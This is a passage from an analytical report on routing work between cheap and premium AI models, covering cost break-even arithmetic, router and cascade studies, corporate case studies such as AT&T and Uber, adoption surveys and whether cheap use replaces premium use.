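When the premium model's cost falls from $2.75 to $1.04, the share of the cheap model's answers that must be accepted for mixing to break even rises from 21% to 55%. Price cuts by frontier providers therefore weaken the case for mixing, unless the costs of cheap models and checks fall at the same rate.

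A fair test of any combination includes the best single model available for the same money. A cascade that tries GLM-5.2 first and falls back to Fable 5 when a check rejects the result saves 39% compared with always using Fable 5. But Sol, which was nearly level with Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index in July, cost less by itself than the cascade. For the cascade to cost less than Sol, the check would have to accept 83% of GLM's results.

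The formula leaves out the cost of checking the premium model's answers. If a person checks both models' work at $5 per check, the condition becomes *c* + *k* < *a* × (*P* + *k*), and the accepted share must exceed 71%. The formula also uses the same premium-model cost for every task, but the rejected tasks tend to be harder and more expensive, so the real saving is usually smaller.

A perfect router would avoid failed attempts and checks. If it sent 60% of tasks to GLM-5.2 and the rest to Fable 5, the average cost would be $1.38 per task. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) derives demanding conditions for much larger savings. Even with DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.04 per task, a perfect router would have to send it 91% of tasks instead of using Fable 5 to cut the bill tenfold.

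### Results on single questions

In tests, routers have gained much less than they could in theory. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten routing methods across 33 models and 21 datasets. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores: 68.0 for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect choice on every question. A fixed assignment by task type, using the model that did best on each dataset, scored 73.1. This beat every router, but a real buyer would have to choose the models without hindsight. Several commercial routers did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

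Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, reached a similar conclusion with 294 questions. The best single model answered 245 correctly for $7.69, while a table that assigned one model to each task type answered 262 correctly for $3.33. Lee ran the whole experiment twice to measure chance variation, and 5.37% of the scores changed between the identical runs. Choosing a different model gave a reliable gain on only 29 questions. The table achieved 21 of those gains, which left eight for a router that reads every request.

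Many trained routers also barely distinguish between queries. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), three versions of a router sent almost all of 3,000 test queries to the same small model, and removing some of their inputs made no difference. *LLMRank* (2025) describes the same tendency in many earlier methods, which learned to send most queries to whichever model did best at a given cost.

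*LLMRouter* (2026) reports the opposite, that learned routers beat the strongest fixed choice. However, its fixed choice was to always use the largest model, which was expensive and gave only mediocre results, so it was easier to beat than the best single model at a similar price.

Cascades have done better against that fairer baseline. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested them on five sets of questions, with eight models and nine ways of scoring the cheap model's confidence. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model on the same budget. Allowing more than two models didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons. The confidence scores came with the cheap model's answer at no extra cost. Most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the answers were much shorter than an agent's work.

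### Results on long tasks

Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, simulated a cascade on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests for each fix. Both models were open-weight. GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, went first, and GLM-4.7, with 355 billion, took over if the small model ran out of time or its fix failed. The researchers ran each model separately and calculated from the records what the cascade would have done. On 466 tasks, the cascade used 16.4% less GPU time than the large model alone. A simulated router that knew from human labels how hard each task was saved 17.9%, so a simple time limit and a test saved nearly as much.

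The small model solved about 43% of the tasks, but the percentage saved was much smaller because its failed attempts used GPU time and the easy tasks it solved would also have been cheaper for the large model. About two-thirds of the saving came from easy tasks. The cascade solved slightly more tasks than the large model alone, but it could not have solved fewer, because every task that failed the benchmark's own tests went to the large model. A company fixing a new bug rarely has such complete tests. The average task also took about twice as long, 84.5 minutes instead of 41.6.

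A study by the company SuperAGI shows why the choice of baseline matters on agent tasks too. In *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a small model explored the code and wrote a page of notes, then a router chose one of four stronger models to write the fix. The system solved 159 of 266 tasks at $0.23 per solved task, while the best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 158 at $1.27. But always giving the notes to the cheapest of the four models worked just as well, so the router added nothing.

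On three benchmarks, the strongest model solved 94%, 91% and 77% of the tasks that weaker models solved. A router therefore has little chance of solving more tasks than the strongest model alone by sending some to weaker models. Its main benefit is lower cost.

Cheap models may be more useful for exploring and planning a long coding task than for writing the code. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 tasks in which they could run a program but not read its code, and had to write one that behaved the same. With GPT-5.6 Sol in charge, adding cheap GPT-5.6 Luna workers to explore and plan gave 47.5% of the improvement that adding Sol workers gave, for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna workers wrote the code, the team scored lower than Sol alone and cost more. A team with the mid-priced Terra in charge and Luna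 workers scored 10.3% below Sol alone.

These teams were meant to improve results by spending more, while Gu and Lin wanted to spend less. Both studies found that cheap models are useful for gathering information and that the strong model should write the code. In Gu and Lin's study, adding a tiny 2-billion-parameter worker reduced the number of solved tasks from 29 to 22 when Sol had no instructions about what to delegate. With the instructions, Sol and the same worker solved 30. But the best division of labour depends on the task. On 16 tasks that came with an outline of the code, Samway and colleagues found that extra workers helped most with writing the code.

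Much of Gu and Lin's saving came from better instructions, so a buyer can save a lot before adding a second model. Claude Code gives subtasks to separate sessions, but by default Sol ran those sessions too. With the new instructions and Sol still doing all the work, the cost fell to 60% of the original and Sol solved 34 tasks. Replacing Sol with Qwen in the subtasks lowered the cost to 33%, not counting the cost of Qwen. With Claude Opus 5.5 in charge, the cost fell only to 69%, because Opus plans first and leaves less routine work to hand over.

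Assigning models to subtasks can also work when both models are inexpensive. *RSI-Router* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B and cut costs by an average of 51.7% on five sets of agent tasks, with results at least as good. The savings were 75% to 82% on simulated housework, science experiments and online shopping, but only 8.1% on SWE-bench Verified. These figures are probably optimistic because they are for the cheapest version that matched the larger model on the test tasks, and they leave out the cost of developing the router.

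### How combinations fail

It is often hard to tell from a request how difficult the task is. Son and colleagues note that of two similar bug reports, one can come from a typo and the other from a fault that runs through several parts of a program. Their system lets the cheap model work for three turns, then uses a small model to predict from its progress whether it will succeed. They rated the system on a scale where 0 is no better than dividing tasks at random and 1 means premium results at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.63 for a version that read only the bug report. They also prove that extra information can never make the best possible routing decision worse, but the proof doesn't count the cost of the exploratory turns.

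Choosing a model for each step is also risky, because a weak answer early on may cause a failure much later. Even a premium model may misjudge which steps need a premium model. *TwinRouterBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 as a router on steps from successful coding sessions. It identified only 7 of the 147 steps that needed the strongest models, so every coding task failed.

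Checks can repeat the mistakes of the work they check. In AutoMix, an early cascade, the small model checks its own answer, so the misunderstanding behind a wrong answer may also lead it to approve that answer. If the cheap model is right on 60% of tasks and the check lets through half of its wrong answers, the accepted share rises to 80% and the cost of the GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 cascade falls from $1.67 to $1.12. But one task in five then ends in an unnoticed error, so the cascade can be right on at most 80% of tasks, compared with 85% if the premium model alone is right that often.

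An accurate check can still waste money. Bouchard found that some confidence scores mainly reflect how hard a question is for every model. A cascade that uses such a score sends the premium model many questions that it will also get wrong.

Changing models during a session loses the discount on cached input. Suppose a session on Fable 5.2 has a history of 100,000 tokens, and an easy next step needs 2,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The step would cost about $0.08 on Fable, where the history is cached. It would cost $0.21 on the cheaper Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the whole history would be billed at full price. Gu and Lin avoid the problem by starting workers in fresh sessions with only a brief.

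But a fresh session lacks what the previous model learned. Son and colleagues discard the cheap model's work and make the strong model start again from the original request, because the cheap model's reasoning can lead it into the same mistakes. NS and colleagues pass on notes from a small model. Most of its claims to have reproduced a bug were false, so software reran each test and deleted the false ones. In a trial on about 100 tasks, the notes seemed to help the three cheaper models and slightly hurt the strongest, though the sample was too small to be sure. Samway and colleagues saw lead models act on partial results or finish before their workers had reported. This lowered scores by about six points, and telling the lead models to wait for every report removed the loss.

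All these systems need upkeep. *LLMRank* notes that many routers need complete retraining when a new model appears, which now happens every few weeks. Microsoft, which sells a router, describes home-made ones as brittle and constantly needing retuning. NS and colleagues designed a router that can add a new model using only 25 to 50 published test results, without retraining. Even a simple cascade needs rechecking, because the share of the cheap model's answers that must be accepted for it to break even changes whenever either model's price does.

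### Products that choose the model

Some companies now choose the model for their users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began routing each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length. The routing system failed for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-5 had seemed much less intelligent as a result. OpenAI soon let users choose manually again.

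Microsoft's cloud customers can send requests to a router that chooses among more than 40 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and others. According to Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, the router first removes models that cannot handle the request, for example because they don't accept images. It then ranks the rest by quality, cost or a balance of the two, as the customer chooses. An experimental feature keeps a conversation on its current model while the cached history is probably still available and the expected quality is similar. InfoQ (2026) noted that Microsoft gave no figures for accuracy, delay or savings over a single model when it announced an earlier version in August. Microsoft did publish software for customers to measure these on their own requests.

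Google's Gemini agent chooses between Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude based on quality and cost. Patience (2026), an analyst at Futurum, argues in *Edition 15* that whoever chooses the model for a company owns the relationship with that customer. The agent lets Google compete for this role even where customers prefer Claude.

A seller that also chooses the model may have different interests from its customer. With a flat subscription, the provider saves money whenever it sends a message to a cheaper model, but the user may get a worse answer. When customers pay by the token, the seller may earn more from an expensive model than from an adequate cheap one. Google has a similar reason to favour Gemini in close cases, since it presumably earns more from its own model than from one it resells. These incentives don't prove that the companies route against their customers' interests,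 and a router that chose badly would lose customers.

*Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) analyses the conflict between provider and user as a game. The provider has a standard model and a reasoning model and wants to serve the user as cheaply as possible. The user wants a solution with little delay, and can ask again or give up. In nearly all cases the provider does best by choosing one model in advance and never escalating. Its choice differs from the user's when the two rank the models differently. In extreme cases the provider gains by slowing its models down, presumably because impatient users then send fewer requests. The analysis is theoretical, and its simple setting leaves out competition from other providers.

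Customers can protect themselves if they can see which model answered. Each response from Microsoft's router includes the model's name, so a customer can compare the router's bills and results with those of one fixed model. That comparison is harder in a chat subscription, where users don't see the cost of each answer.

A company can also control the choice between models itself. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new model helps AI agents judge their next move* that Microsoft-Decision-1, a model Microsoft released in October, rates a fixed set of options and can be used to route requests or assess answers. The customer's developers define the options. Because the model gives a probability for each one, they can also set how high that probability must be before the software acts without a second opinion, so the model can serve as the check in a cascade.

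The November version, Microsoft-Decision-1.1, is built on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. A decision on a 2,000-token request costs less than a hundredth of a cent. Microsoft reports an average accuracy of 78.8% on 102 benchmarks. These cover much more than routing, so a company would have to measure the model's accuracy on its own decisions to calculate what the errors cost.

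## How companies divide the work

Some heavy users of AI now routinely send simple work to cheap models and keep premium models for coding and other hard tasks. Most other businesses are still testing open-weight models or don't use them. Companies' own accounts are the best evidence of which model does what, but most come from companies pleased with their savings. Surveys and payment records show how common it is to divide work this way.

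### AT&T

AT&T, the American telecoms company, processes about 45 billion tokens a day and has more than a thousand internal uses for AI. According to Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*, the company built a router that picks the most cost-effective model for each task. Open-weight models write all its summaries of customer-service calls. They also help run the network, where a model that AT&T customised with telecoms data finds the causes of faults. In an article from The Information, quoted in Gergely's *The Pulse*, AT&T vice-president Mark Austin says developers still use frontier models to write code but can use cheaper ones to summarise code submitted earlier.

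Published figures for the share of AT&T's AI work that runs on open-weight models are not fully consistent. Andy Markus, the company's chief data and AI officer, put it at about 25% in the Dow Jones story of 12 August 2026. *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI* (Tan, 2026) reports that he told the New York Times in early September that the share had been 20% in May, had since reached 40% and might soon reach 60%. On 27 September the Financial Times also gave 40%, with a target of 70% within a year, according to a Chinese summary, 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). The Information had reported 40% in August, but for employees' queries, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. Markus's figures could be shares of tokens, requests or applications, so part of the rise may come from a change of measure.

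The savings are also hard to reconcile. Markus cited cuts of 80% to 90% in certain applications, and told Tan that AT&T was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. Austin said that routing had cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56%, with a 2% loss of quality. Gergely presents this as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, which the passage he quotes doesn't support. Moving 40% of the work can't cut a bill by more than 40%, even if the new models are free, unless that work was unusually expensive, so the 80% must apply to particular applications or include other savings, such as lower prices. For its employees' use of Anthropic and OpenAI, AT&T aims only to keep spending flat.

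AT&T has made the shift without using Chinese models, though it studies them. It uses Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron. Austin estimated that open-weight models were generally six to ten months behind the frontier, and said they were "just as good or better" than older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Models as capable as the previous winter's frontier are evidently good enough for a large part of AT&T's work.

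### Support, sorting and other high-volume work

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up whose AI assistants manage email and calendars, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4 in June 2026. Its founder, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) that Anthropic had been the company's largest expense, above the payroll for more than two dozen employees, and that the switch had saved millions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal reported on 11 June that Lindy found V4 as good as Anthropic's Sonnet at handling inboxes, calendars, email drafts and meeting transcripts, for about a tenth of the cost, according to 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic急了？* (2026). Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range model, so the comparison doesn't show that V4 could replace Anthropic's best. Lindy also replaced its main supplier entirely rather than mixing models.

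Airbnb uses 13 AI models, including Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. SlashGear's *China's Open-Source AI Models Might Be Outpacing American Companies In Cost* reports that Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said the company relied heavily on Qwen and made little use of OpenAI's latest models in production because others were faster and cheaper. He was describing Airbnb in 2025, before most current models existed.

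Pinterest's chief executive, William Ready, told investors in the summer of 2026 that open-weight models cost the company less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed models. He also said they performed better in Pinterest Assistant because Pinterest had trained them further on its own data.

This kind of work comes up constantly in nearly the same form, so a company can test a cheap model on thousands of past examples before relying on it. Mistakes also usually do little harm. A customer who gets a poor answer can ask again or reach a human agent, and a user can correct a badly sorted email in seconds.

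### Drafting, summaries and internal chat

Many companies looked for cheaper models after their AI bills outgrew their budgets. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 59% of executives said their AI spending was significantly above expectations or budget, according to EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026). In January 2026, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI that year. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year.

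Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, told the Financial Times that the company had begun moving some queries from non-technical users to open-weight models, according to a Korean summary, *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서* (이, 2026). He also said that closed frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra and Claude Fable were already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. This implies that Tinder will have little reason to pay for anything better once open-weight models match the current closed ones, but not that open-weight models can do 90% of the work today. The summary gives no figure for Tinder's savings.

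Digital Realty, which runs data centres, divides its work between models by how sensitive the data is. It built an internal chat system on open-weight models and switches between these and commercial closed models according to the task. Some company data goes only to models on its private infrastructure. Scott Wallace, a director there, told the Financial Times that customer data never enters an outside frontier model. A question that involves customer data therefore goes to an open-weight model even if a closed one would answer it better.

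### Coding

Several companies still pay for the best models when they write code. Jon Gordner, who runs the start-up Comment.io, told NPR that saving a few dollars with a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team then spent two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes. His company uses subscriptions that sell tokens at a large discount, and he expects to look at Chinese and open-weight models when those discounts end. Even Jerry Tang, whose company Atlas Cloud sells access to many models, told the New York Times that closed models remained best for heavy-duty tasks like coding.

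Other coding tasks have moved to cheaper models. Detail, a company that uses AI to find software bugs, shifted about 90% of its workload from Claude and Google's Gemini to its own custom model and Z.ai's GLM. Its founder, Dan Robinson, told the Wall Street Journal that his team first finds a model that works well and that its engineers like, then looks for ways to make it affordable.

Uber spent its annual AI budget in the first three months of 2026. According to Gergely, it later cut its cost per AI request by 34% and per session by 52%, and its total spending has stayed flat since March despite much heavier use. Uber made many changes at once, including using open-weight models, giving subtasks to cheaper models, setting reasoning effort to medium by default and shortening long histories automatically. Gergely judges "from the outside" that open-weight models brought the biggest gain, but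 the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

Uber's own code review costs suggest another explanation, which is that a company can get much of the saving from cheaper models without leaving the frontier providers. The most expensive frontier model Uber tested cost $2.50 per review, the cheapest frontier model $0.50 and the most expensive open-weight model $0.30. Switching from the most expensive frontier model to the cheapest would save $2.00 per review, and switching from there to the open-weight model would save only another $0.20. Some open-weight models cost less than $0.30, and the models may differ in how many problems they find.

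Databricks, which sells a gateway for business AI traffic, got a similar result when it tested models on its internal programming tasks. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), OpenAI's small closed model GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 both succeeded on 89.1% of the tasks, at average costs of $0.05 and $1.62 respectively. Two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1, reached 93.1%. Opus 5.5 had no advantage on these tasks to justify its higher price, but Databricks chose the tasks and earns money from hosting open-weight models.

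### Legal work and research

Mistakes in legal work are expensive and hard to spot, but Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, reportedly had the cheaper GLM-5.2 attempt tasks first and called Claude Fable 5 only for the hard ones, an arrangement close to a cascade. 金融界's short item *开源模型逼AI巨头打补贴战，OpenAI和Anthropic高估值承压* (2026) relays this from another service's monitoring and doesn't give the share of tasks that reached Fable or the amount saved.

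In August Harvey launched Tenet, a legal model it built by training Kimi K3 further. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* describes how Harvey hired lawyers to invent disputes and case files and then grade models' reasoning about them. Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra said that the company already sent each task to whichever model suited it, and that Tenet added an option designed for law. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports Harvey's claim that Tenet outperformed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. OpenAI is an investor in Harvey, so Harvey had at least one reason not to build a model that competes with OpenAI's.

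Similarly, Thomson Reuters will move document-review tasks from Claude to an in-house model it developed from Alibaba's Qwen.

Both companies have large collections of legal material or lawyers to produce it, and both sell legal products, so they can spread the cost of training over many customers. Few businesses can copy them. In 2026 only 10% of AI developers trained models further for their own use, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those relied on outside partners. The figures are from a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, summarised in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

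There is less evidence on research. Victor Su-Ortiz, who markets the Chinese developer MiniMax's models, told NPR that the best closed models may do better at research and deep reasoning, and recommended MiniMax's for repetitive, high-volume coding. His admission is somewhat credible because it goes against his commercial interest.

### What decides which model gets a task

Companies divide work between models only partly by difficulty. Legal document review is harder than many requests to an internal chatbot, but Thomson Reuters moved it to a cheaper model because it could train and test one for that task. The harm an error would do and the ease of catching it matter more than difficulty, as expected from the cost per accepted result.

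Whether switching to a cheaper model is worthwhile depends on how many tokens a company uses. Closed models cost an average of about $0.70 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.13, according to 观察者网's account of a Menlo report. At those prices, moving all of AT&T's 45 billion daily tokens from closed to open-weight models would save about $25,650 a day, enough to cover a $20,000 legal and security review within a day. A company with a thousandth of AT&T's traffic would save about $26 a day and need more than two years to cover the same review, by which time developers would have replaced the model several times. Actual savings would differ because the averages cover different mixes of work, but AT&T would still save about a thousand times as much as the smaller company.

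Data from Vercel, which runs a gateway to many models, fit this pattern. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that teams making 100 to 1,000 requests a month regularly used one model on average, teams making 100,000 to a million used eight, and those making more than 10 million used 35. The cost of switching isn't the only reason for the increase, because bigger companies also have more kinds of work.

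Companies also tend to move a task to a cheaper model only after they have made it work. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Fitz Nowlan, a vice-president at the software company SmartBear, said his team had spent a year and a half finding valuable uses with little concern for cost, and was now asking whether it could deliver the same value for less. Robinson's account of Detail is similar. Companies may therefore still use premium models for some tasks only because they haven't yet got round to moving them.

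Rules about data can override these considerations. Markus calls open-weight models non-negotiable for AT&T because they give it control over where its data goes, and AT&T can run them in its own data centres. One interviewee in Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026) put the cost of the hardware needed to run a model in-house at about $30,000. Some companies also consider where a model comes from. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese open-weight models tend to perform better, but that she didn't know whether Tanium wanted to offer them to its customers. Nowlan is less worried about a model's origin because political bias is unlikely to affect the technical workflows his company is testing.

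Another motive is to guard against losing access to a model. Some developers had already built products on Fable 5 when it was withdrawn, according to Palazzolo's *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*. A company worried about this may keep an open-weight model available while still sending most of its work to a closed one.

Companies in the same industry don't always divide the work the same way. In Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?*, a commentator named Renski argues that most telecoms companies shouldn't bother with open-weight models, because they buy their technology and don't compete on software. He recommends open-weight models for financial services and e-commerce. AT&T does use them, but it has 100,000 employees and far more AI traffic than most companies.

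### How much the success stories prove

Companies that saved money with a cheap model have more reason to tell reporters than companies that tried one and went back to Claude, because savings appeal to investors and customers. The same few companies also appear repeatedly in the coverage. Dow Jones, The Information, the New York Times and the Financial Times all covered AT&T within seven weeks, and Lindy appeared in both the Wall Street Journal and NPR.

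The companies reported the savings themselves, often as "up to" figures and usually in comparison with an expensive model. Some of the savings did not come from open-weight models. Speakers at a September conference credited both open-weight models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with keeping their costs down, according to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*.

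Public accounts could also understate the shift. NPR found that many companies are wary of advertising their use of Chinese models because of the politics. This unreported use may be large, since Menlo's report attributes 89% of American business spending on open-weight models to Chinese ones.

### How common mixing is

Surveys and payment records avoid some of these problems, but the organisations behind them have interests too. Menlo Ventures, which published *2026* (2026), is an investor in Anthropic and benefits if frontier providers look strong. Companies that run gateways benefit if customers believe they need many models.

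| Source | Date in 2026 | Who or what it covers | Finding | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | September | 400 US decision-makers | open-weight models have 19% of usage and 4% of spending | invests in Anthropic |
| Ramp, in Nolan | July | Ramp's customers that pay for AI | 6.1% pay a platform that serves open-weight models | sells spending controls |
| Vercel, in Constellation Research | June | business customers of its gateway | about one in eight runs an open-weight model in production | sells a gateway |
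| Databricks, in Le Monde Informatique | July to November | over 10,000 organisations on its gateway | 72% have used more than one provider | sells a gateway, hosts open-weight models |
| Gartner, in Dow Jones | August | business uses of AI | under 10% run on open models | sells advice |
| Capgemini, in EconoTimes | November | 259 executives | 58% expect to use more open-weight models | sells advice |

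Ramp's and Vercel's figures suggest that about one business in ten used open-weight models seriously in mid-2026. Ramp's figure is probably too low, because it leaves out companies that run these models on their own machines and may miss those that use them through a large cloud provider. Vercel's is probably too high, because its customers have already chosen a product designed for switching between models. Tan writes that most US companies use both open and closed models, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

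The Databricks result overstates how many companies use several providers at the same time. Databricks counts every provider a company has called since 20 July, so a company that tried a second provider for an afternoon still counts as using two. The share of companies with a single provider fell from 64% in July to 28% in November, but under this method it could hardly have risen.

In mid-2025 Menlo found that open-weight models had fallen from 19% to 13% of business workloads in six months, according to BigDATAwire, and Menlo's latest report gives 11% for last year. If the three reports measured the same thing, the 19% Menlo reports for 2026 only returns open-weight models to their share in early 2025, although in a much larger market. Their low share of spending is largely due to their lower prices. If they handled 19% of tokens at $0.13 per million and other models handled the rest at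 $0.70, they would account for about 4% of spending.

Respondents may also be unsure what they use. In VentureBeat's September survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, 27% of those that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight (*VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report*, 2026). Payment and traffic records are better evidence on this point because they don't depend on what a manager remembers.

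Large companies seem more cautious than the publicity suggests. Scott Likens, who leads AI engineering at the consultancy PwC, told Kulp in August that open-weight models were among the three subjects clients raised most, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point". Nowlan and Kaur were still running tests. Rajeev Singh, chief executive of the software company Smartsheet, said his company used mostly Anthropic's and Amazon's models and might one day send simple tasks to open-weight ones. In January, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) reported in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that a few leading laboratories still dominated, based on a survey of chief information officers at 100 of the world's largest companies. Their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in Harvey.

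Companies most routinely mix models within a single frontier provider's range. In Ramp's data for July, Fable 5, then Anthropic's best model, accounted for only 6% of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic. The other 94% of tokens were for cheaper Claude models. These figures don't show how many customers switch between models from task to task, since some may never have used Fable.

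Businesses are still mostly experimenting with open-weight models rather than using them routinely, and use tends to rise in bursts. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Kulp that adoption spikes when a new Chinese model attracts attention. In the two weeks before 27 July, just after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, about half the customers of the software company Hex added Kimi to their workflows, according to 金融界. Gartner nevertheless expects open models to support more than half of business uses within two years.

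## Does cheap use replace premium use?

When a company gives work to an open-weight model, a frontier provider may or may not lose a sale. Substitution is cheap use that replaces premium use, such as Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek. Market expansion is cheap use that would not otherwise have happened. For example, a museum might have a cheap model describe a million old photographs, a job it could not have afforded at premium prices, and Anthropic would lose no revenue. The larger the share of growth in open-weight use that comes from substitution, the harder frontier providers will find it to hold their prices.

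### Two markets with the same shares

Most public evidence on this question consists of market shares, which can be the same whether cheap use replaces premium use or adds to it. Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens a month from closed models at $3 per million. Open-weight models then become available at $0.30 per million and reach 69% of all tokens, roughly their share on the marketplace OpenRouter in early June 2026. The table shows the market if every open-weight token replaced a closed one, and if none did.

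| | Before | All substitution | All expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed tokens | 100 million | 31 million | 100 million |
| Open-weight tokens | 0 | 69 million | 223 million |
| Spending on closed models | $300 | $93 | $300 |
| Spending on open-weight models | $0 | $21 | $67 |
| Open-weight share of tokens | 0% | 69% | 69% |
| Open-weight share of spending | 0% | 18% | 18% |

In both cases, open-weight models account for 69% of tokens but only 18% of spending, because their tokens cost a tenth as much as closed models' tokens. Yet closed developers lose more than two-thirds of their revenue in one case and none in the other.

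Total spending is more informative than shares, since it falls in the first case and rises in the second. But it can't fully show whether cheap use replaced premium use, because closed use might have grown without the competition. If customers would have bought 200 million closed tokens without the competition but bought only 100 million, the closed developers lost half their potential sales even though their revenue never fell.

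In the ideal experiment, described by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a seller would give a random selection of customers access to a new model and compare their use of other models with everyone else's. The next best evidence would be records of each customer's spending on every model before and after adopting a cheap one. Either would give the diversion ratio, the share of a new model's use that would otherwise have gone to a particular older model. Sellers hold such records but seldom publish them, so researchers mostly work with the totals that OpenRouter publishes for each model.

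### What happens when a new model arrives

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily token counts for 249 models on OpenRouter from 11 January to 11 April 2025. For each of three releases, he chose the existing models most likely to compete with it and checked whether their use fell as the new model spread.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gained users quickly, and the initial jump levelled off within a few weeks. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, soon had more use than any comparable model, and use of those models did not decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users without a visible drop in use of other models, though Google was offering it free with a cap on use. Fradkin concludes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet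 mainly replaced an older Claude model and that the Gemini releases expanded the market.

His method assumes that nothing else important happened at the same time and that the release did not itself bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away. The second assumption is doubtful for the Gemini models, because a programmer who had been buying Gemini from Google and moved to OpenRouter would add tokens there without adding any to the market. OpenRouter's growth could also hide substitution. Its daily tokens rose from about 50 billion to over 250 billion in those three months, so a model could lose customers to Gemini and still show rising use.

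Demirer and colleagues extended the analysis to more releases. Most of Claude Sonnet 4's use replaced use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model that xAI released in August 2025, gained a large share of OpenRouter use within a week, while use of Claude Sonnet 4 continued on its earlier trend. Grok's release was the only major one followed by a clear jump in OpenRouter's total tokens, as market expansion should produce. But xAI was giving the model away in Roo Code, a popular coding app, so the case shows little about what people will pay for.

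Demirer and colleagues also had records for each customer of Microsoft's Azure cloud. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell immediately and steeply. Azure's closed models came mainly from OpenAI, so this was again largely one developer replacing its own product. The OpenRouter releases were all closed models, so they are better evidence about new and cheap models in general than about open-weight ones.

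Customers that use models from several providers at the same time, a practice called multihoming, can easily move work between them. But a customer that adds a cheap model need not give up the premium one. Fradkin found a mix of models in all four apps he examined, two for coding and two for chatting with invented characters. That doesn't show that individual users mix models, because each user might stick to one.

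The Azure records come closer to showing this, although they count models rather than providers. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. A substantial minority sent at least 15% of their tokens to a second model.

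### Why a flat line is not a price response

If customers leave premium models for cheap ones because of price, use of premium models should respond strongly to price changes. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use that follows a 1% change in price. At an elasticity of −1, a 10% price cut increases use by roughly 10% and leaves the seller's revenue about the same. At −0.1, the same cut increases use by only 1%, so revenue falls, and the seller could raise its price without losing many customers.

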